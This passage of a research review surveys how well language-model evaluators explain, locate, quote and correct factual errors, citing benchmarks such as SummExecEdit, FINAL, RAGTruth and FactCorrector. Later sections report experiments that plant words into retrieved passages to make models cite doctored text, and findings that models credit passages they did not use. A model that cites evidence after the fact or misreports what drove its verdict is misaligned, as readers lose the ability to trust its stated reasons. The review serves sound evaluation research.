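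Explanations with several faults are counted only under the first one found. Some faults do more harm than others. An irrelevant addition wastes readers' time but still lets them find the error, whereas an explanation that blames the wrong part may lead them to change a true statement and leave the false one in place. Treating omissions as errors might be the easiest fault to reduce, since the prompt never told the models that omissions don't count.

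Thorat and colleagues found no link between these faults and particular models or prompts. But different models tended to make similar mistakes on the same summary, so a second model's agreement with an explanation is weak evidence that the explanation is right.

### Grading explanations automatically

People can't grade thousands of explanations for every new model, so Thorat and colleagues tested whether a language model could do it. Two of the researchers graded about 1,200 explanations by hand. Both graded 300 of these, and their grades on those 300 correlated at 0.885. The team then had four models grade explanations with four prompts. The table shows how well each model's grades correlated with the manual ones.

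| What the grader sees besides the explanation | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and altered summary | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Original and altered summary | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Both summaries and the reference explanation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Reference explanation only | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

A grader given only the source and the altered summary has to find the error itself, which is also the evaluator's task, before it can tell whether the explanation is right. If it misses the error, it may accept any plausible explanation. With a reference, the grader only has to decide whether two short texts make the same point.

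The written reference isn't essential for a strong grader. GPT-4o did almost as well when given the original summary instead, because comparing it with the edited version reveals the edit. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from the original summary and did best when given only the two explanations.

However, scores that correlate highly with human scores can still be too high or too low. GPT-4o, using the reference-only prompt, produced all the explanation scores in the joint-score table, and it seems to grade more strictly than people do. One of the researchers graded samples from 14 models with both evaluation prompts, and the manual average was higher than GPT-4o's in all 28 cases. For Claude 3 Opus, the manual average was 0.90 on 29 explanations, compared with GPT-4o's 0.73 over the whole benchmark. With an explanation score of 0.90, its joint score would be about 0.60 instead of 0.49. GPT-4o's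 scores may be lower because a grader given only the reference can't recognise a valid explanation that makes a different point.

*R-Align* (2026) applies the same principle to judges that compare two responses. Its grading prompt extracts the decisive points from a human expert's explanation and then checks whether the judge's rationale includes them.

In ordinary use, nobody knows the error in advance, so there is no reference to grade an explanation against. A model asked whether an explanation is correct may then approve almost everything. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested this on explanations of why a system had denied a request. Three judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. These ratings barely separated explanations that gave the system's true reasons from those that did not, scoring 0.54 to 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is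 perfect. One judge, Luna, reached 0.97 when asked the more concrete question of whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed.

Automatic ratings on datasets that have only labels, such as GPT-4.1's ratings of FaithLens, deserve less trust for the same reason. Checking that the explanation fits the verdict is no substitute, since Mikhailov and colleagues found that rationales fit wrong verdicts about as well as right ones. An operator could plant errors in documents like those the evaluator will see and grade its explanations of them. The grades would only estimate how well the evaluator explains naturally occurring errors.

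### Explanations by newer models

The newest models that Thorat and colleagues tested are Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, from early 2025. No scores for later models on SummExecEdit seem to exist, so it is unknown how often current models correctly explain a fact-checking verdict. The closest evidence comes from judges that compare two answers to a question.

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted an error in one of two answers and asked seven judges for a short rationale and the better answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked whether each rationale named the planted error. It accepted 622 (89%) of 700 rationales that accompanied correct verdicts. This rate probably overstates how well the same models would explain errors in summaries, because comparing a flawed answer with a correct one is much easier than searching a long source.

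On a subset of items that at least one judge got wrong, Li and colleagues also multiplied each judge's accuracy by its share of good rationales, a measure similar to the joint score. GPT-4o-mini fell from 75.0% on rationales alone to 20.3% on this measure, because it rarely picked the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 85.7% to 76.9%. Judging by the percentages, each judge's rationale score on this subset is based on only 4 to 13 rationales, so the ranking is very uncertain.

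The grader was again too strict. A person who reviewed 120 of its decisions disagreed with ten, and in all ten the grader had rejected a rationale that the person accepted. The person could see the grader's decisions, which may have raised the agreement. For benchmarks without planted errors, Li and colleagues wrote another grading prompt that asks only for a specific, substantive reason. They never checked its grades against human judgments and left its scores out of their tables.

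Evaluators can still give the right label without the right reason. *MedHal-Loc* (2026) tested detectors on medical texts with one planted error each, and AdaTriple+, the second-best at detecting errors, located them no better than chance. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models' reasons for preferring one response over another with human experts' reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's score for matching the experts' reasons was almost 50% lower.

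In one example, the user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. Both models picked the right response. o3's reasons included three of the experts' four points, one of which was that the other response was too long. The smaller model's reasons included none of the experts' points. It praised the right response for its emoji and for a heading containing "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length.

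Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons. More than 40% of the models' own reasons may have been right, since each model could list only five and experts sometimes gave as many as seven.

Wang and colleagues also used the experts' reasons in training. Their reward is a score for matching those reasons, set to zero if the verdict is wrong, so a correct verdict with bad reasons gets a low reward. Compared with rewarding the verdict alone, this raised the match with experts' reasons from 25% to 37% and accuracy on two judging benchmarks by 3 and 7 points. FaithLens's explanation reward, which requires only that a weak reader reach the right label, had no reliable effect on accuracy. Rewarding the right reasons may work better, but it requires an expert's reasons for every training example.

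## Listing every error in a text

An evaluator tested with a planted error has one error to find, but real summaries often contain several. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found more than one error in about 45% of the summaries in FINAL, their benchmark from September 2025. Someone who wants to repair such a summary needs a complete list of its errors.

Listing every error in a text is harder than flagging the text, because a correct flag requires finding only one error. Suppose an evaluator detects each error with a probability of 57%, independently of the others. In a summary with three errors, it will detect at least one 92% of the time, but all three only 19% of the time. It can also list things that aren't errors, which lowers its precision even if it was right to flag the summary.

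### Five ways to record an error

Scoring a list of errors requires deciding what counts as one. Peisakhovsky and colleagues illustrate the options with a short article about Philips and a summary of it. In the article, Philips sold more than 250,000 units on Amazon, which prompted an investigation, and after a month the police concluded that Philips could continue operating without restrictions. According to the summary, the police investigated Amazon after a record number of sales and ordered it to stop operating. The summary contains three errors: the article mentions no record, the company investigated was Philips, and the police let it continue operating.

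| Format | What an evaluator might record | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | "Amazon" | The other two errors don't involve a name |
| Span | "ordered by the police to cease operations" | Could mean that someone other than the police gave the order |
| Atomic fact | "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations" is unsupported | Could be the company, the authority or the action |
| Question and answer | When was someone investigated? "Following Amazon's record number of sales" | Could be the company, the timing or the record |
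| Free description | The summary has the police closing the company, but they let it continue | Two correct descriptions can use different words |

Atomic facts also make errors hard to count. The one mistake about the company makes every fact that mentions Amazon wrong, so a program has to merge the duplicate errors.

Smaller questions can reduce the ambiguity. Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, split a text into questions that each cover one relation between a verb or event and a participant. In one example, a summary says that a man died of measles, but the article leaves the cause of death open. If "The man died of measles" is checked as one atomic fact, it is unsupported. If it is split into two questions, the article supports the answer to who died but not the answer to how he died. For 27% of the verbs and event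 nouns in their data, some answers were supported and others weren't.

The choice of unit also changes how wrong a text appears. Cattan and colleagues score the measles summary 7/12 with their questions and 1/5 with atomic facts. Even with the small questions, it isn't always clear what is wrong. One unsupported answer is that an inquest has been opened. The inquest is in the article, but it has yet to open, so the error is in the tense.

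The free-text descriptions in FINAL can express any error, but a program can't compare them word by word with a reference list, so scoring them requires another language model.

### How FINAL scores a list

FINAL reuses summaries from DeFacto, whose annotators had already explained what was wrong with them. Peisakhovsky and colleagues could use only a quarter of those explanations unchanged, mostly because annotators had described several errors in one explanation. They separated and corrected the others, and added errors that a language model had helped to find. The resulting dataset has 1,405 summaries, of which 1,121 contain a total of 2,131 errors and 284 contain none.

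The judge, GPT-4o, receives the summary, the reference list and the evaluator's list, and pairs entries that identify the same error. For example, one summary describes squatters at a gold mine in northern Peru. The reference list includes "Peru", "gold" and "northern" as three errors because the article mentions none of them. The evaluator lists "northern" and "gold", and also the omission of a police officer's death. Two of its three entries match, so its precision and recall are both two thirds. An evaluator that lists the same error more than once gets credit for it only once, and the repetition lowers its precision.

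Measured against human matches on 140 summaries, the judge had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92, which is accurate enough to compare prompts that differ by several points. But the judge accepts a match regardless of the reason the evaluator gives, so a high score on FINAL shows that an evaluator found the factual errors, not that it explained them correctly.

### Results for four models from 2024

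Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. The table averages their scores.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Worked examples | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Chain of thought | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| FActScore-style pipeline | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Yes-or-no question first, then chain of thought | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
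| Perfect filter first, then chain of thought | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| The same, with a hint that the summary contains errors | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Chain-of-thought prompting raised the average F1 by 14 points over the plain prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved the most, from 0.40 to 0.67, which was the highest single score without the perfect filter. It had found only 26% of the errors with the plain prompt.

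The pipeline splits a summary into atomic facts, describes the errors in each fact and merges the duplicates. Peisakhovsky and colleagues conclude that free reasoning works better than fixed steps like these. However, about three quarters of the difference comes from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fell from 0.57 to 0.42. GPT-4o and Llama scored within a point of their chain-of-thought results. In the experiments on claim splitting, the effect also depended heavily on the model.

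Telling the models that a summary contained errors raised their average recall by only about one point and lowered their precision by more than five. If the models had missed errors mainly out of caution, this hint should have led them to report many of those errors. It mostly produced false alarms instead, which suggests that the models didn't recognise the errors they missed.

### The cost of asking yes or no

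Asking first whether the summary contains any error raised precision but lowered recall from 0.57 to 0.42, because a summary that passes this first question never reaches the second, and any errors in it are missed.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues then compared two ways of judging a summary. In one, the model reasoned step by step and answered yes or no. In the other, it listed all the errors it could find, and a program rejected the summary if the list had any entries. Listing errors gave a higher F1. The yes-or-no question had higher precision but missed more of the erroneous summaries.

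The models reasoned in both cases, so a lack of reasoning can't explain why the direct question produced weaker results. Peisakhovsky and colleagues suggest that having to find every error makes a model read more thoroughly. If so, an operator who needs only a label might still get better results by asking for a list of errors and discarding it.

That advice depends on how common errors are. About 80% of the summaries in FINAL contain one, so an evaluator that rejected every summary would have an F1 of 0.89 on the erroneous ones. Extra flags therefore lower scores only slightly on this benchmark. Where most summaries are correct, the same extra flags could do more harm than good, as they did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the JSON template in FACTS Grounding.

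### True statements that the source does not contain

To find out why models miss errors, Peisakhovsky and colleagues sorted 150 missed errors from each model into four groups: true information that the article doesn't contain, false information that it doesn't contain, altered details, and details combined wrongly. In one example of the last group, a summary called research groundbreaking when the article had used the word for the mission. The largest group for every model was added true information, such as the correct name of the asteroid Ryugu. It made up 102 of GPT-4o's 150 errors, while added false information made up 17.

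These figures alone don't prove that true additions are harder to notice, since such additions may be the most common kind of error. Two further tests address this.

In the first, annotators turned each addition that GPT-4o had missed into a question and answer, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer was correct. For the true additions, it usually gave "correct" a probability close to 1, so the model already contained most of these facts.

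In the second test, annotators replaced the true additions with similar but false ones. For example, if an article named no city and its summary correctly placed a protest in London, they might substitute another British city. The model had missed all of the true additions but caught 88.1% of the false ones, although the source supported neither. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because the test used only errors that the model had missed once, and it might have caught a few of them on a second attempt. Peisakhovsky and colleagues do not report a second attempt, but chance is unlikely to explain most of an 88-point difference.

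The evaluator was therefore partly judging whether the summary was true, rather than whether the source supported it. Benchmarks that plant false statements may overestimate evaluators for the same reason, since a model can reject a falsehood from memory without checking the source.

A model can also rely on its own knowledge over a source that contradicts it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked only whether the candidate matched the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. In one case, the reference and the candidate both named the racing driver Lando Norris, but the judge marked the candidate incorrect. The table shows the judges' accuracy on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

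| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Accuracy barely changed when the replacement was an answer the judge believed, so the judges could follow the procedure when it didn't conflict with their knowledge. Prompting for a chain of thought did not solve the problem, but both reasoning models in the table did far better than the others. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

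This is good news about newer evaluators, but it covers only half of the problem, because Lee and colleagues tested short references that contradict what the evaluator knows. In most of the errors that FINAL's models missed, the source did not address the point at all, so the evaluator had no conflict to notice.

### What evaluators list by mistake

Peisakhovsky and colleagues also examined 100 false alarms from each model. They illustrate the types of false alarm with a correct summary of the article about the Japanese spacecraft Hayabusa2.

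| Type | Example of a wrong objection |
|---|---|
| Overlooked information | The article does not mention that the samples returned to Earth. (It does.) |
| Missed deduction | The article does not identify Hayabusa2 as Japanese. (It mentions a Japanese spacecraft and then names the probe.) |
| Omission | The summary leaves out that the mission was a major achievement. |
| Overly literal reading | The summary has "spacecraft" where the article has "probe". |
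| Invented error | The summary implies that the landing was recent. (It does not.) |

Missed deductions and omissions were the most common mistakes. Evaluators in SummExecEdit also treated omissions as errors, but its prompt didn't exclude them. FINAL's prompts cover only facts in the summary, and some explicitly exclude omissions. The models listed omissions anyway, so a clearer instruction may not be enough to prevent this mistake.

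A reader can quickly disprove a reported error that stems from an overlooked passage if the evaluator has to quote the source. An invented error could take longer to disprove, since the reader has to search both texts for something that is in neither.

### Marking the wrong words

Most other benchmarks for locating errors use spans, which a program can score without a judge. In the best known of these, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024), two annotators independently marked each of almost 18,000 responses. They agreed 91.8% of the time at the level of whole responses, but only 78.8% at the level of spans.

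GPT-4-turbo had an F1 of 63.4 for flagging responses and 28.3 for marking spans. It found 61% of the marked text, but more than four fifths of what it marked was text that the annotators had accepted. (The two F1 scores count different things, responses and characters, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to the difference in difficulty.)

An evaluator can also find an error and still get a low span score. In one RAGTruth example, the source gives 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for ultrasound pictures, and the response gives 20 to 32. The annotators marked "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". An evaluator that marked only "20 and 32" would have received an F1 of 0.27, even though those two numbers are the error.

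People disagree about such boundaries too. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a competition for marking errors in chatbot answers in 14 languages, used several annotators for each answer. According to *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a span went into the main reference if more than half of the annotators marked it. The score was the number of characters marked in both the system's output and the reference, divided by the number marked in either.

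Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, scored each annotator on the English answers against the majority of the others, as if that person were a competing system. The annotators averaged 0.561. A high-ranking system by Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, averaged 0.531 across languages. The two figures cover different sets of answers, but they suggest that a person would score about 0.55 and that nobody should expect a score near 1.

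More lenient scoring can reward marks that are too short. Belikova and Rykov propose a measure that gives full credit for any mark that lies entirely inside a reference span. The ultrasound example would score 1 by that measure, but so would an evaluator that marked a single character in every span, as their test confirms.

### Newer models

FINAL's four models are from 2024, and the evidence on their successors comes mainly from span benchmarks. On RAGTruth, Dong and colleagues list a span F1 of 51.8 for o3. GPT-5 tends to mark too much. It found 71% of the annotated text, more than GPT-4-turbo did, but its precision was only 31%.

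*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined nine test sets covering six tasks, including summarisation and translation. GPT-5-mini reached an F1 of 0.498 with reasoning and 0.425 without. Reasoning helped the small model Qwen3-4B more, raising its score from 0.298 to 0.442, partly because the model marked errors in fewer correct texts. Su and colleagues had found almost no benefit from reasoning, but they had prompted ordinary models to reason, whereas GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-4B were trained to do so.

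GPT-5-mini detected errors more often than its F1 of about 0.5 suggests. It marked at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 reference spans (74.9%). Marks that were too long exceeded the reference by 23 words on average, and those that were too short fell 31 words short.

Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 examine the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini missed completely, and it attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. If that is right, GPT-5-mini marked at least part of about 89% of the genuine errors. But no person checked GPT-5.4's decisions. GPT-5.4 may also share the weakness that FINAL exposed, which is accepting statements that are true but unsupported. It would then wrongly classify the annotators' marks on those statements as mistakes.

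Two studies give a partial picture of which errors remain difficult. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) tests evaluators on summaries of conversations. GPT-5 did moderately well and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well at detecting information from outside the conversation, but all the judges struggled with sentences that changed the meaning of what someone had said. Each prompt described only one type of error, and looking for one type may be easier than finding every type at once. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) reports an F1 of 52.0% for GPT-5.4 at marking the wrong words in texts written by people. Many of those errors require outside knowledge to detect, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model checks a text against a source.

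Stronger evaluators may also produce longer lists. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, had two judges look for added claims in the same answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found many more than a smaller Claude Haiku model, and the choice of judge changed how the two models that wrote the answers compared. The pilot also ran RAGAS on twenty answers that its author labelled by hand. The RAGAS results differed from the author's labels on five, because RAGAS counts everything that isn't in the source as unsupported, including advice, simple arithmetic and the sentence "I don't have that information".

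## Checking quotations and proposed corrections

Quotations and proposed corrections are easier to test than explanations, which only someone who already knows the error can grade reliably. A program can search the source for a quotation, and anyone can apply a correction and check the new text, so neither test requires trusting the evaluator.

### Three checks on a quotation

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
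|---|---|---|
| Does the string occur in the source? | The evaluator did not invent the passage | Whether the passage has anything to do with the claim |
| Does the passage support or refute the claim? | A reader can confirm the verdict from the passage | Whether the rest of the source changes its meaning, and whether the evaluator relied on it |
| Does removing the passage change the verdict? | The verdict depended on the passage | Whether the verdict was right |

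The first check takes little effort, but someone has to decide what counts as a match. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept exact copies, copies that differ only in formatting, and copies with an ellipsis in the middle. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark of legal citations, has similar rules. It leaves words like "[W]here" out of the search because the brackets mark a letter that the quoting lawyer changed. Accepting ellipses is riskier. If a source states that a drug did not reduce mortality, the quotation "the drug did … reduce mortality" would pass, because all its words appear in the source in the same order.

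A genuine quotation can also be irrelevant. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer naming Berlin as the capital of Germany. One document says so, while another says "Berlin has the best night-life". If an evaluator quoted the second document, the quotation would pass a string search but would neither support nor refute the claim.

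A person can see this immediately, but automating the second check requires another language model, which also makes mistakes, as the double-check in FACTS Grounding did. In *CiteEval* (2025), the judge both rates and repairs the citations. In its worked example on time dilation, the judge deletes one citation and adds another to a passage that attributes the effect to the constant speed of light.

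The third check compares two probabilities. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines it for statements in a generated answer, and the same formula works for a verdict *v*, a source *S* and a quoted passage *q*:

effect of *q* = P(*v* | *S*) − P(*v* | *S* without *q*)

If the probability of "supported" falls from 0.95 to 0.15 when *q* is removed, the effect is 0.80. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the source may make the same point twice or the model may have learned the fact in training. These cases can be distinguished by deleting every supporting passage. If the evaluator still answers "supported", it is relying on something other than the source.

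Removing a passage is a better test of whether the model used it than asking the model. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) found that an untrained model credited the passage for its answer 98% of the time when the passage had influenced the answer, and 65% of the time when it had not. Training on examples of what the model would have answered otherwise cut the 65% rate to between 21% and 38%. The 98% rate fell less, to between 86% and 92%.

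Removing information can also show that a judge relies on something other than the text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice that a cited document is no longer in force. The judges had the texts and a publisher's record of replacements. When the researchers deleted some links from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer replaced documents than when they had only the texts, usually without commenting on it. A quotation from the text would have misrepresented how those judges decided.

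### How often quotations fail

The best recent figures come from models that answer questions, not from evaluators. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave fourteen models sections of medical guidelines and 222 clinical questions, and told them to attach a verbatim quotation to every claim. A program checked whether the quotations were genuine, and a language model judged whether they supported the claims. The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that passed each stage. The last column shows the percentage after a second search of the same sections supplied better quotations where possible.

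| Model | Has a quotation | Quotation is genuine | Supports at least part of the claim | Supports all of it | Supports all of it after a second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

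Large current models rarely invent quotations. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the string search, compared with 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, though some that failed may be loose paraphrases. Completely irrelevant quotations were also rare among the large models. For Haiku, about one in six claims with a genuine quotation got no support from that quotation.

The large models' most common error was quoting text that covered only part of the claim. The part left out may be the false one. In the Apollo 11 summary, for example, a quotation giving Aldrin's age would support only half of the statement that both men were 39.

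Evaluators may do worse than these figures suggest. A model that writes its own claims can limit itself to those it can support with a quotation, but an evaluator has to find evidence for claims that somebody else wrote, some of them false. *GenAudit* (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a tool does this when it shows evidence and suggests edits. The tool returns the numbers of the relevant sentences instead of copying them, so it cannot misquote them.

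On Wikipedia summaries, only 38.5% of the sentences GPT-4 picked were ones annotators had linked to the claim, compared with 86.4% for Flan-UL2, a fine-tuned model. These figures probably overstate how many sentences were irrelevant, because annotators linked only the minimum needed, so a second relevant sentence would count as a mistake. When people rated Flan-UL2's choices directly, on other kinds of documents, they judged 95% relevant and found the evidence sufficient for 86% of summary sentences. The reasoning models that Eliav and colleagues checked by hand were about as good at finding the right passage with CLATTER's prompt.

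### When there is nothing to quote

A verdict that the source does not mention a claim is harder to inspect, because there is no passage to apply the three checks to. Confirming it means reading the whole source, since one overlooked sentence could disprove it. A keyword search isn't enough, because the source may only imply the claim, as the Apollo article does with the landing date.

Claude Opus 5's own quotations did not fully support 414 of its 658 claims. In their second search, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found full support for 316 of these in sections the model had already been given. An evaluator that took a weak quotation to mean that the source lacked the information would have wrongly rejected about three quarters of these 414 claims.

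An operator could ask the evaluator for the closest passage, as one of the FACTS prompts does. The operator could also reverse the removal test by inserting a sentence that states the claim and checking whether the verdict changes to "supported". A change would show that the evaluator can detect a plain statement, though it could still have missed an indirect one in the original.

### Citations attached after the answer

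A model may also produce an answer first and then cite a passage that seems to support it. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalisation*. The citation can still be correct, so checking it against the source won't reveal this.

One experiment tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to answer questions from retrieved documents. After the model had answered a question with citations, the researchers copied a few of the cited words, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of another passage and asked the question again. They usually left the passage that had originally supported the answer in place. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

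Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalised, and *The Deterministic Horizon* repeats the figure for current systems in general. But the experiment measured how often one model cited a doctored passage, not the share of its ordinary citations that it added after forming its answer. Wallat and colleagues present post-rationalisation as a conjecture, because inserting words into the passage may change how the model arrives at its answer.

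Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with a control in which they planted nothing. In one case, the model correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead.

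For relevant but uncited passages, the rates on four datasets were 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9%. These are lower than 57% partly because the studies counted answers differently. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the original statement, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all answers. The planted words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when they had not been planted, so the stricter count would raise the highest of the four rates to roughly 25%. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the model and its method of citing.

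When the doctored passage was one that the answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited it somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases. This rate is misleading, because in the control, without the planted words, the model cited the passage in 100% of cases. The high rate came entirely from how the researchers had chosen the passages.

Rewarding a model for correct answers did not solve the problem. Three search agents trained this way from the same Qwen model followed the planted words about as often as the original, and one followed them slightly more often. Khan and Bhuyan's test would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. None of these models was acting as an evaluator, but an evaluator that states its verdict before quoting is in a similar position, and it too could easily choose a quotation because the words match.

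### Testing a correction by applying it

To test a proposed correction, a checker applies the edit, compares the new text with the source, and counts the errors fixed, the errors left in place, and the correct statements damaged. A single score for the new text may not reflect damage to correct statements. For example, deleting everything except one true sentence would bring the share of supported statements to 100%, even if the deleted text included other correct statements.

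*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits an answer into single facts, retrieves evidence from the web and estimates how likely each fact is to be true. A language model then rewrites the answer using the list of doubtful facts and the evidence against them. In a human study of 30 answers, FactCorrector corrected 67.4% of the incorrect facts and left 26.4% undercorrected. It preserved only 60.9% of the correct facts and failed to preserve 27.7%. The rest were partly preserved or impossible to assess.

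The answers contained an average of 2.3 incorrect facts and 4.4 correct ones. At these rates, the system fixed about 1.6 errors per answer and lost about 1.2 correct facts. A lost fact may have been left out of the answer or replaced with a falsehood, which is more harmful, but the study doesn't separate the two.

The automatic scores look much better. With Llama 3.3 70B, the share of supported facts rose from 78% to 97%. However, the program that calculated this score also tells FactCorrector which facts to change, and the system keeps a revision only if the score improves. The human study is therefore more informative, despite its small size.

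Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also ran the system on 100 true claims, which needed no correction. A separate judge found the output equivalent to the original for 87% of claims with Mixtral, 78% with Granite and 60% with Llama. A simpler method that rewrote the claim from retrieved passages scored only 6% to 13%. This test is easy to run on any evaluator that proposes corrections, because it needs only texts known to be correct.

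*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) describes FAVA, an earlier system that labels the type of each error and edits it. Correcting a wrong name or relation usually requires replacing only a phrase. Invented, subjective and unverifiable statements have to be deleted, as do sentences that are wrong as a whole. FAVA's edits raised the share of supported facts in biographies by 3.3 to 9.3 percentage points, depending on which model had written the biographies. ChatGPT's edits without retrieved documents lowered the share by 0.5 to 8.1 points. The share covers only the facts that remain after editing, so it doesn't show how many correct facts FAVA deleted.

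GenAudit's test measures how often its edits damage correct text. Annotators reviewed its edits to summaries by eight models, accepted or rejected each one, and fixed any errors it had missed. About 4% of the words in the summaries were wrong. The table converts the published rates into counts per 10,000 words.

| | Fine-tuned Flan-UL2 | GPT-4 with four worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong words removed or replaced (of 397) | 160 | 162 |
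| Correct words removed or replaced | 8 | 405 |

Flan-UL2 and GPT-4 both found about 40% of the wrong words, but GPT-4 changed roughly fifty times as many correct ones. Some of those changes may have been harmless rewording. The comparison also favours Flan-UL2, because the annotators had seen its suggestions and not GPT-4's. Even so, a reader would have had to check many unnecessary changes before accepting all of GPT-4's edits.

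Annotators accepted 78% of the replacements Flan-UL2 suggested. Most of the model's edits were deletions, as were most of the human fixes for unmentioned content in DeFacto. Krishna and colleagues could get the model to find about 60% of the wrong words by having it reconsider words it was unsure of, but the share of flagged words that were actually wrong then fell from 95% to about 40%.

FAVA found only 14% of the wrong words in the same summaries. Its training task, which relied on Wikipedia passages, was very different. A successor, *FRED* (2025), fine-tuned four small models to detect and edit errors. Its version of Phi-4 detected errors in FAVA's data better than OpenAI's o3, though o3 had not been fine-tuned for this.

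### Whether drafting a correction improves the verdict

A correction might help the evaluator as well as the reader, since comparing a text with a corrected version could make the error easier to notice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *REVISEVAL* on judges that choose the better of two responses. Their method picks one response at random and has a model improve it, using the other as a guide. The judge then compares both originals with the revised text.

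This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, from 50.3% to 64.0%, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 52.6% to 63.7%. Most of GPT-4o's gain came from knowledge and reasoning questions, while its accuracy on coding fell slightly. GPT-4 Turbo got worse at mathematics.

The method needs two calls, but extra computation doesn't seem to explain the benefit. On another benchmark, a majority vote over three ordinary judgments raised GPT-4's accuracy from 72.6% to 74.9%, while one revision and one judgment raised it to 79.0%.

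These judges had no source document, so the reviser had to rely on its own knowledge. In fact-checking, doing so could lead the evaluator to accept true statements that the source doesn't contain. The judges also had to choose between two responses, whereas a fact-checker has to decide whether a single text contains an error. When GPT-4 scored individual summaries, revision raised the correlation with human scores only from 0.318 to 0.336, and those scores covered several qualities besides accuracy.

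*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested whether models could find the first wrong step in a student's solution. This task is closer to fact-checking in one respect, because the model can be given a reference to check against. On the harder of two datasets, GPT-4o found the step 39.3% of the time unaided and 43.7% with the correct solution in the prompt. This rose to 49.4% when it first used that solution to write a corrected version of the student's work. A corrected version keeps the student's method, so it is easier to compare with the original line by line.

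Bad corrections lowered accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B-Math often left the first error in place and altered later steps to force the right answer. On the easier dataset, its accuracy fell from 45.0% unaided to 19.1% with its own corrections. Every solution in the study contained an error, so the experiment doesn't show whether drafting a correction would also cause false alarms.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested how well language models find mistakes and, separately, how well they fix them, using chains of thought for tasks such as sorting words. The best model at finding mistakes, GPT-4, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported none, 52.9% of the time. They then told PaLM 2 where its own first mistake was and had it rewrite the solution from that step. Across five tasks, this fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers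 and made 0% to 11% of the right ones wrong. With a randomly chosen location, rewriting fixed only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers and made 7% to 16% of the right ones wrong.

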